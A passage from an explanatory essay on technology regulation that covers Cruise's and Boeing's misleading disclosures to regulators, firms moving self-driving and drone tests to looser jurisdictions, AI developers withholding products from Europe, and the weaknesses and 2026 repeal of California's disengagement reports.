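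The omission may also have been part of a pattern. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA, it found four more that needed additional details about what its driving system had done. All four involved low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

### How the DMV found out

The DMV received no formal report describing the crash. California had a collision form with space for a description, but Cruise did not file it because it had concluded that the form applied only to cars on a testing permit. The robotaxi had been running on a deployment permit, the more advanced of the two. The DMV had to rely on the video call and an emailed summary that did not mention the dragging.

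Four days after the crash, Forbes reported a city politician's claim that the robotaxi had dragged the woman 20 feet. But the DMV said in its order that it had learned of the robotaxi's second movement only by talking to another government agency. A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that this other agency was NHTSA.

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the collision. On 13 October, Cruise's staff instead played a nine-minute video with only six camera views. They left out the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The officials said this was not what they had asked for, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day. Three days later, DMV and Highway Patrol officials told Cruise's staff in person that the company had misled them.

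On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times. The Highway Patrol, whose staff had attended the same meeting, told CalMatters that it agreed with the DMV's account.

The discovery depended on a fair amount of luck. NHTSA happened to ask for a copy of the video, someone there watched it to the end, and the two agencies talked. If the DMV had been Cruise's only regulator, it might have had nothing but a news story as evidence against the company's account.

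### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, an "us versus them" attitude to government, and a basic misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to its regulators.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the company was not determined to hide the crash. It sent the regulator a complete video the same afternoon and played it half a dozen times for the city's police. The employees dealing with NHTSA had prepared an answer about the car's second movement and expected to need it. The company was also badly organised. Different employees attended different meetings, some of them did not know about the dragging, and the leaders never brought them together to compare notes. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, claimed that he did not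 know during the DMV meeting that the car had dragged anyone.

Bad organisation explains only part of this. Fenrick knew about the dragging and its importance, and saw that regulators had not understood it, yet she approved a report that left it out. Others seem to have been relieved that the DMV did not ask. Several people saw the regulators' mistake and did not correct it, which was enough to keep the regulators misinformed even without a plan to deceive them.

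The review lacked interviews with some witnesses, which matters most where the evidence is least clear. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so it heard the officials' side of the disputed DMV meeting only through documents and Cruise's own staff. During Cruise's own early inquiry, two operators who had been monitoring the cars remotely that night told the company what they saw. One of them remembered the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off almost a quarter of its staff. One then refused an interview and the other never replied. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) reports that another operator on duty that evening said nobody from Cruise had ever asked about the crash.

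The law firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith noted that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', even though Cruise had mentioned the dragging in its third report to NHTSA only at General Motors' urging. Smith also thought the firm had been too gentle about Cruise's dealings with the press. He believed that Cruise had misled the public and at some point had begun to do so intentionally.

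These criticisms are fair, but the report was not a whitewash. Most of the evidence against Cruise comes from it, including the messages that make its conclusion about intent seem lenient.

Cruise later admitted more than its lawyers had. In November 2024, as part of a deal that let it avoid a trial, the company admitted to a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission does not flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel's findings, because it concerned the written report and the law firm had concentrated on the briefings. A company may also admit a charge because a trial would be worse, and the announcement did not identify any employee who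 had meant to obstruct NHTSA. Even so, the admission makes it hard to treat the omission as a clerical error.

A regulator is better off if it can act without having to prove that a firm intended to deceive it. The DMV suspended Cruise because of what the company had failed to disclose and how this hindered the department's work, so it did not have to prove intent. Federal prosecutors took more than a year to do that, which would have been far too slow to take a dangerous car off the road.

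### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing omitted information about the 737 MAX before the aircraft was on sale, and this affected what pilots learned about it. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a new version of an old airliner. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

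Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 its engineers extended the software to the low speeds flown just after take-off and before landing, and let it move the tail about four times as far. They also let it act on a single sensor's reading. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down during a normal climb.

A separate group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need before they switch from one version of an aircraft to another. Boeing had a strong interest in its decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required training in a flight simulator. In 2016 the group provisionally decided that a short computer course would be enough, on the understanding that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions.

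That November, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, discovered in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told them, and later asked the FAA group to keep MCAS out of its training report. The final report, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals most airlines gave their pilots. Boeing admitted these facts in its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department.

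According to a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's test-flight staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for training did not. Boeing had never sent the agency documents that fully described the change, and nobody at the FAA put together what its different offices knew.

### Employees who acted for the regulator

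Delegated certification made this easier. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to examine and approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and certification would take far longer without them, but Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, describes how Boeing staff worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic.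 Several employees with this authority knew about the test, but the Committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

Delegation contributed to the failure by leaving fewer people at the FAA who understood the software well enough to notice that something was missing. But FAA staff made the training decision themselves, and Forkner misled them directly. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input, and gave the agency more say over which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf.

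### How the Boeing case came out and how it ended

Researchers could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, and NHTSA could watch Cruise's video. Outsiders had no comparable way to discover MCAS, because it operated only in unusual conditions and most pilots had never heard of it. They learned of it only after a crash in October 2018, when a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta and the aircraft fell into the sea with 189 people on board. The flight recorder showed the tail moving to push the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise it.

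Boeing then told airlines about the software, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019, killing 157 people.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance programme. Prosecutors also charged Forkner, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

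In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025 the department offered not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. Many of the victims' families objected. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that he did not think the dismissal was in the public interest but had no power to refuse it.

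## Do firms move to places with looser rules?

Uber trucked its self-driving cars to Arizona the morning after it took them off San Francisco's streets. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been urging the company on social media to leave California. In a statement quoted in KPBS's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Cars From California To Arizona* (2016), he said Arizona welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), issued the same day, named the absence of special permits and licences as part of the state's appeal.

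Arizona's rules came from an executive order that Ducey signed in August 2015. It let companies test self-driving cars as long as someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct it if necessary. That person needed a driving licence and the company's authorisation, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Unlike in California, companies did not have to apply to the state or report anything to it.

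Uber was already in Arizona before it fell out with California. It had been testing on public roads there since August 2016, according to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*. The emails show Ducey's staff setting up meetings for the company and helping it approach Phoenix officials about a ban at the airport, so the state government that was supposed to oversee Uber was also courting it. (Ducey's spokesman denied that any of the testing had been secret.)

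KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona* reported that Uber had warned it might take its cars to friendlier places. But *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that Uber declined to comment on whether its trouble in California had prompted the move. Uber probably sent these particular cars to Arizona because of the dispute, but it would have tested there anyway.

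Uber also returned to California. In early March 2017 it said it would apply for the state permit it had refused to seek in December, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* reported that the DMV granted the permit within days, for two cars and 48 test drivers. From then on, Uber tested in both states.

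### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

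Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" at different times, and each time the label changed it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for the next second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms. By then, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. The system therefore sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

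Uber relied on the driver to catch such failures. She spent about a third of the drive looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

Uber had made this lapse more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

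Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in seventeen and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB concluded that the driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" also contributed.

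### Would stricter rules have prevented the crash?

The move to Arizona did not cause the crash by itself. Uber was also testing in San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto, and its weak supervision of drivers was a company-wide problem. California required Uber to train its test drivers but did not require a second person in the car. A distracted driver could have killed someone in San Francisco while Uber held a valid permit.

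A regulator that examined Uber's methods before testing began would have had a better chance of preventing the crash. It could have asked how Uber would deal with drivers who stopped paying attention, a well-known risk when people supervise a machine that usually works. Nobody in Arizona was responsible for asking this. The state updated its rules on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, but the new order required a written statement only from companies testing without anyone in the car. Uber didn't file one because it always had someone in the car.

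Pennsylvania's rules show what such a review can involve. The state had no guidance of its own while Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. In July 2018 it introduced a permit that requires a company to explain how it will deal with tired and inattentive drivers. A company that wants to test at more than 25 miles per hour must also put a second person in the car or give a lone driver extra training. Uber's car in Tempe had been traveling at about 45 miles per hour with one driver. State officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced these rules.

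Arizona suspended Uber's testing on 26 March. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), Ducey called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. The suspension had little immediate effect because Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, and in May the company closed its Arizona programme for good, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). The suspension applied only to Uber. In November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had, and in 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

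CBS News' *Uber loses self-driving test permit in California* reported that after the Arizona crash, with Uber's California permit about to expire, the state's DMV told the company that any new application would have to address the investigations in Arizona. A firm that wants to return to a strict state must therefore account for its record elsewhere. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with a permit, two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

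### Testing abroad

Amazon moved some of its drone tests out of the United States because US approval was slow. In early 2014 it began asking the FAA for permission to test, outdoors, small drones that would fly themselves ten miles or more to deliver parcels. Misener (2015), an Amazon vice president, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Paul Misener* that American permission had taken over half a year, while no other country had made the company wait more than one or two months. Other countries had also approved a whole category of drones, so Amazon could change a design without applying again. The FAA approved one particular drone in March 2015, but Amazon had stopped testing it by then.

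One of Amazon's foreign sites was in British Columbia, only 2,000 feet from the American border. According to the Guardian's account of a visit there, reposted in sUAS News' *Amazon tests delivery drones at secret Canada site after US frustration* (2015), the company had the Canadian government's full blessing. Amazon was avoiding a slow American regulator, but it was still regulated in Canada.

Lee (2015) reported in *Feds OK Amazon's delivery drone tests (for real, this time)* that the FAA's administrator, Michael Huerta, defended the agency's caution. Huerta said that a drone without a pilot needed some other way to see and avoid aircraft, and that the agency could work quickly or "do it right". The aviation news service AIN (2015) reported that in April 2015 the agency nevertheless gave Amazon a broader permission and announced a faster process for all applicants. Amazon's complaints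 may have helped, though many other firms were waiting too.

Going abroad let Amazon test delivery drones earlier, but it still needed FAA approval to deliver parcels in the United States. In 2016 Britain allowed it to experiment with drone flights beyond the operator's sight, according to Amazon's *New Programme Will Explore the Safe Use of Drones for Delivery* (2016). The FAA certified Amazon as an air carrier in 2020 and later allowed it to fly beyond the operator's sight in the United States too. The agency was still deciding where Amazon could fly in May 2026, when it completed an environmental review of deliveries in Florida (FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2026)).

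Rational Vaccines, an American start-up, moved a trial abroad without putting it under another regulator. In 2016 it tested a live herpes vaccine on about twenty people, most of them Americans, who travelled to the Caribbean island of St Kitts for the injections. William Halford, the company's co-founder and a researcher at Southern Illinois University, had no permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and had not submitted the trial to an ethics board, the usual protection for participants. After Kaiser Health News revealed the trial in August 2017, the government of St Kitts said that nobody had asked for its approval.

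Halford had died two months earlier. Kaiser Health News reported in 2018 that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation. By then it was also known that Halford had injected people with the vaccine in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013, so not all of the conduct took place offshore.

The FDA also controls which drugs and vaccines companies may sell in the United States. It accepts data from foreign trials it did not authorise, but only if the trials met recognised standards, including independent ethical review. The St Kitts results were therefore of little use for getting the vaccine approved. The company may still have benefited from them, because investors including Peter Thiel put millions of dollars into the company in 2017, after the trial. If a regulator can only reject the results of a bad trial, companies can still have other reasons to run one, and the rejection comes too late to protect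 the people who took part.

### Tesla in Texas and Nevada

Tesla has kept a driver in its cars in the Bay Area while launching a driverless service in Austin, Texas. The Austin service began carrying passengers in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee in the car.

Texas did not require a permit when Tesla's service began. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars that had insurance and recording equipment and could obey traffic laws, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. The legislature had just passed a stricter law requiring state authorisation, and a group of its members asked Tesla to wait until that law took effect in September, but Tesla went ahead. The authorisation requirement has applied since 2026, but authorisation depends largely on the company's own declaration that its cars meet the legal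 conditions.

Nevada gives its regulator more control. In late July 2026, the state issued an interim order that limited Tesla to ten cars around the Las Vegas Strip (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). In August, it replaced that limit with an approval for up to 5,000 cars, but Tesla could not put them all on the road at once. State staff must first verify that the company has met conditions such as those on insurance and vehicle inspections, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry. Tesla must also report crashes and get approval before it changes its service area.

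Neither state makes a company work through California's sequence of permits, so Tesla has moved the driverless stage of its business to places where it can start sooner. It can keep its Californian customers by serving them with a driver.

### Why firms still apply in strict places

Waymo also launched first in a state with looser rules. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in 2023. Like Amazon, it gained experience under looser rules before seeking approval in a stricter jurisdiction where it wanted customers. Firms that do this still need the stricter regulator's approval before they can offer the product to the public there.

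Many companies start testing in California even though it requires a permit. In January 2019 the state had 62 active approvals for testing with a driver, although 21 states had no rules on such testing a few months later, according to the NTSB. This is limited evidence that looser rules don't attract firms, because many developers have their engineers in California, which makes testing there convenient, and a firm can hold a permit while doing most of its driving elsewhere. The list had shrunk to 30 firms by March 2025, but several developers had closed or merged in the meantime, so the decline does not show that the rules drove firms out.

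Pennsylvania is a better test because its permit was voluntary. By late 2019, all six companies testing there had applied for one, and the state had sent every application back for more information before approving it. Officials thought the companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval, which was probably worth the paperwork after a death had damaged public trust in the whole industry.

Research on other industries supports this. Economists have long asked whether strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with weaker ones. Adam Jaffe and three colleagues reviewed the American evidence in 1995 and found little evidence of a large effect on competitiveness. Energy, labour and transport usually matter more to a factory's owner than the cost of pollution controls. But in 2005 Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found that averages across industries hid a stronger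 effect in those that could move easily. A fleet of test cars is much easier to move than a steelworks because it fits on a few trucks.

Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust, which other states adopted and carmakers built cars to meet. Anu Bradford, a law professor, describes a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide. In her account, this depends partly on whether a company can cheaply make a separate product for each market. If it can, it may follow the rules only in Europe.

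### What AI developers have done

AI developers can make a separate offer for each market very cheaply, since keeping a model out of a country may take little more than blocking its users and changing the terms of service. Several companies have done this in Europe:

- In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data.
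- Google left the European Union out when it expanded its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023. It postponed a planned European launch after Ireland's data regulator said it had not received the privacy assessment it needed, and launched in July with changes.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of competition rules. It introduced them on European iPhones the following spring.
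- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next Llama models that handle images in the EU, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 withheld those models from European companies, though Europeans could still use products that others built with them.

These cases are documented decisions about where to offer a product. None involved moving staff or model training out of a regulator's reach, and the rules at issue mainly concerned personal data and competition. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a duty to test for severe risks would keep a model out of Europe. In the first three cases, the company delayed or interrupted its service for four weeks to about ten months before launching or restoring it. In the Italian and Bard cases, the company also changed the product to satisfy the regulator.

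Threats to leave have been less reliable. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" there if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. Companies have a reason to exaggerate while legislators are still deciding, so legislators should give such warnings less weight than a decision that has already lost a company customers.

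The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters. The EU's AI Act also applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, even one based elsewhere. Arizona could attract Uber's tests because California's permit depended on where the cars drove. If a law instead depends on where the customers are, a developer can escape it only by giving up those customers. An American state can write its law this way too, unless Congress overrides it.

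This gives a large market a good deal of power over what developers sell there, but less over the risks its residents face. A robotaxi that stays in Texas cannot hit anyone in California, but criminals elsewhere can still use a dangerous model withheld from Europe to attack European hospitals or banks. The developer can also train the model and use it internally in another country without offering it to Europeans.

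Safety testing may spread to other countries more easily than other requirements. A developer can write separate privacy settings for Europe, but what it learns by testing a model for dangerous abilities before a European release applies to that model everywhere. This knowledge can protect people in other countries only if the developer runs the tests before releasing the model there, and a European rule cannot ensure that if Europe gets the model last.

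## Did California's disengagement reports work?

California required firms testing self-driving cars to report every year how often the cars had stopped driving themselves. The DMV published these disengagement reports for more than a decade, so anyone could compare firms by miles driven per disengagement. In April 2026 the department abolished the reports after deciding that they revealed little about safety.

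### What firms had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a firm to count two kinds of event. In one, the car left autonomous mode because of a failure in its technology. In the other, the "safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately. (For a car without a driver, the second kind was any case in which someone's safety required the system to be off.)

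By 1 January each year, the firm sent the DMV a list of disengagements for the twelve months to the end of November. Each entry gave the type of road, who or what started the disengagement, and the cause in plain language. The firm also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

The duty to report disengagements began when a firm received a testing permit and covered only testing. The separate rules for deployment permits did not include it. This limit made some sense at first, because the reports tracked unfinished technology and a takeover is easiest to define when a test driver is in the car. But most of the driving eventually became exempt. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and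 September 2025. All firms together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Tesla did not have to report takeovers by its customers, who supervise a Level 2 system.

### What the figures showed

Waymo and Cruise had impressively low rates, each with about one disengagement every 10,000 miles from December 2017 to November 2019, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) puts the leading firm's 2019 rate at 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. An American motorist drives roughly that far in a year.

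The industry average was very different. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) summarises a study by Boggs and colleagues of every report from September 2014 to November 2018. Firms reported 159,840 disengagements in 3.7 million miles, or one every 23 miles, but two firms had filed about 147,000 of them. These were probably Apple and Uber, whose 2018 lists were so long that other researchers had to split them into several files. Both firms gave "operator takeover" as the explanation for every takeover by a driver. Boggs and colleagues excluded both firms, planned tests and some other cases. Human drivers had started 75% of the remaining 5,731 disengagements.

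In the reports for 2022 and 2023, Khan and colleagues found that drivers had started 86% of disengagements, some of them "out of an abundance of caution". Only 4% of the entries had a distinct description. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found similar repetition in the 2023 data alone, where 6,584 entries contained only 312 different descriptions because firms filled in templates. The rule required enough detail for a lay reader to understand what had happened, but most entries did not provide it. According to Ward, one group that tried to turn the reports into simulated test scenarios found that many entries contained too little information to reconstruct the event.

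*Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) found that disengagements fell even though the cars were driving further, which may mean that the technology had improved. It also found that firms collected their data differently and tested in different conditions, so their figures were hard to compare.

If disengagements were a good guide to danger, the number per crash should stay fairly steady. An early study reviewed by Ward found one crash for every 178 disengagements up to January 2017. The totals to November 2018 include 124 crashes, or one for about every 1,290 disengagements. Most of that change probably comes from the two firms that reported very many disengagements. Their cars may have been much worse than everyone else's, or the firms may have counted disengagements that others left out, but the reports don't show which.

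### How the number moves when the cars stay the same

Suppose Firm A drives 10,000 miles on quiet roads and has 10 disengagements, while Firm B drives 10,000 miles downtown and has 100. Firm A's disengagement rate is ten times lower, but that may be only because it chose easier roads.

Now suppose that Firm B's managers review its 100 takeovers, decide that half were precautionary, and leave those out. The reported figure doubles to 200 miles per takeover, although the cars drive the same way as before. Firm B could do this without lying, because the rule counted a driver's takeover only if safe operation required it, and the firm decided when it did.

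Firm B could improve its figure further by changing its route. If it moved 9,000 of its miles to quiet roads and its cars did as well there as Firm A's, it would have 9 disengagements on those roads and 10 downtown, or one every 526 miles, with the same software. A firm that took on harder streets would drive fewer miles per disengagement. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) recommends adding details of the testing area to the reports for this reason.

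The most dangerous way to improve the figure is to have drivers wait longer before taking over. Suppose Firm B tells its drivers to do this. In 60 of the 100 cases, the car recovers on its own. In the other 40, the driver takes over late, in one of them too late to avoid a crash. Firm B now reports one disengagement every 250 miles and climbs the public ranking, though its testing has become more dangerous. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) found in *Autonomous Vehicles* that test drivers in the earliest reports took 0.83 seconds on average to take control after a disengagement. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 37 feet in that time, so a driver who hesitates first has little room left.

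Disengagements can fall even without such an order. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that drivers who come to trust a car step in less often, even if the system has not changed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that better software probably makes drivers less alert, so they may miss more of the dangers that remain. If neither the car nor the driver notices a danger and it passes by luck, it is not counted. They concluded that it was wrong to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety, and that doing so gave firms a reason to improve the number instead of the car.

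They also warned against relying on a falling trend in disengagements. Their statistical models, fitted to 51 months of Waymo's data, could forecast its disengagements well enough to plan future tests. But a software update can make a car worse, and a forecast based on earlier versions will not show this until the failures start.

Some of these problems can be fixed. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what would have happened in the disengagements from 6.1 million miles of driving if the driver had not stepped in. It reported the cases that would have ended in contact alongside the real collisions. This separates needless takeovers from those that prevented a collision far better than a count does, and it removes the reward for delaying a takeover. However, the results depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and an outsider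 would need Waymo's data to check the results.

### What the reports were good for

The best defence of the reports is that they were public and came out every year. They showed who was testing, with how many cars and how far. The last set, for example, showed that almost half of the year's test miles had been driverless. Researchers valued the reports because the other large public datasets, which developers release from their cars' cameras and sensors, contain no crashes or disengagements. Sinha and colleagues needed more than three months to turn the reports for 2014 to 2019 and the state's crash reports into usable spreadsheets, partly because some manufacturers had submitted handwritten forms. The DMV could have solved that problem with a standard template.

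The reports were a weak enforcement tool. They covered testing on public roads well, but they stopped at deployment, when a firm's cars start to drive far more. People outside the firm also could not easily check whether a report left out a takeover, because a takeover leaves no trace on the street, and the driver worked for the firm, which also owned the car and its logs.

The reports were also hard to verify. A firm that omitted a takeover could sincerely believe that safety had not required it. To prove the firm wrong, the DMV would have needed the car's recordings, which the annual report did not include.

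There is little evidence that the reports changed what firms did, apart from making them count disengagements. The DMV has acted against the permits of only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly. In both cases it first stepped in after crashes or other incidents on the road. Publicity may have pushed some firms to improve their software, but it would also have pushed them to make their figures look better, and either could explain the downward trend in reported disengagements.

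### The repeal

The DMV at first planned to expand the reports. Its August 2024 draft would have made them monthly, which San Francisco's transport agency welcomed (SFMTA, 2024). The city's transportation authority went further in its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), asking the DMV to set safety standards based on rates of collisions, injuries, stalled cars and disengagements, to collect the same data from testing and deployment, and to publish all of it.

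Manufacturers opposed any expansion, arguing that drivers often disengage for routine reasons and that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The California DMV accepted this and dropped disengagement reports from its proposal in December 2025, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. In its final explanation, it wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

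The change may be right even though the industry wanted it. Zhao and colleagues, who did not operate a fleet, had made much the same criticism six years earlier. But the DMV described its old rule inaccurately. It wrote that firms had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, when the rule covered only technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the reports were full of routine takeovers, firms were reporting more than the rule required, and the DMV could have told them what to leave out instead of narrowing the definition. It could also have asked for recordings of a sample of takeovers.

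### What replaced them

For cars with a test driver, the main replacement is a monthly report of "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures", which are malfunctions that prevent the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. When a test driver takes over in response to one, the firm reports the time, the place to within a few yards, and the cause.

What the new rule requires firms to report depends on what counts as a malfunction. In the Tempe crash, nothing in Uber's software had broken, since Uber had not designed it to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. If the driver of such a car brakes in time, the old rule would clearly require a report, because safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, a firm could argue that the system had worked as designed and there was nothing to report. That argument could apply to many disengagements, since Khan and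 colleagues attributed 45% of those with a known cause to errors in predicting what other road users would do or in planning the car's own path.

The DMV can reasonably answer that its definition includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and that firms can choose causes such as weather and the actions of other road users, which are not broken parts. The DMV can also ask for more information about a failure. But the firm still makes the first decision, just as it judged whether safety had required a takeover.

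Reports of hard braking leave less to judgement. During testing, a firm must report each time a car in autonomous mode brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (7 miles per hour). The car's instruments can record this automatically. The DMV limited the requirement to roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. This excluded many city streets. The DMV also dropped a plan to make firms explain the cause of each event. Counting hard braking also gives firms a bad incentive, because they can lower the count by making their cars slower to brake, which can be dangerous, as Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe showed.

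Firms must now report their monthly mileage in deployment as well as testing, which closes part of the old gap and lets the DMV calculate rates. The public will benefit only if the department publishes the data. The new rule does not require it to, but the department published the disengagement reports without being required to and could do the same with the new data.

The new duties began in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The DMV added this delay in January (California DMV's *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period*, 2026). The last disengagement reports end in November 2025. For the nearly nine months in between, firms seem to have had no duty to report either the old data or the new, although they still had to report crashes.

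Outsiders are best placed to check the reports of "vehicle immobilizations", which firms must file for both driverless testing and deployment. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Other drivers, bus operators and fire crews see these stops happen and can contradict a firm that fails to report one. The firm must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Until now, the DMV learned of such cases only from the news and social media, according to the California State Assembly.

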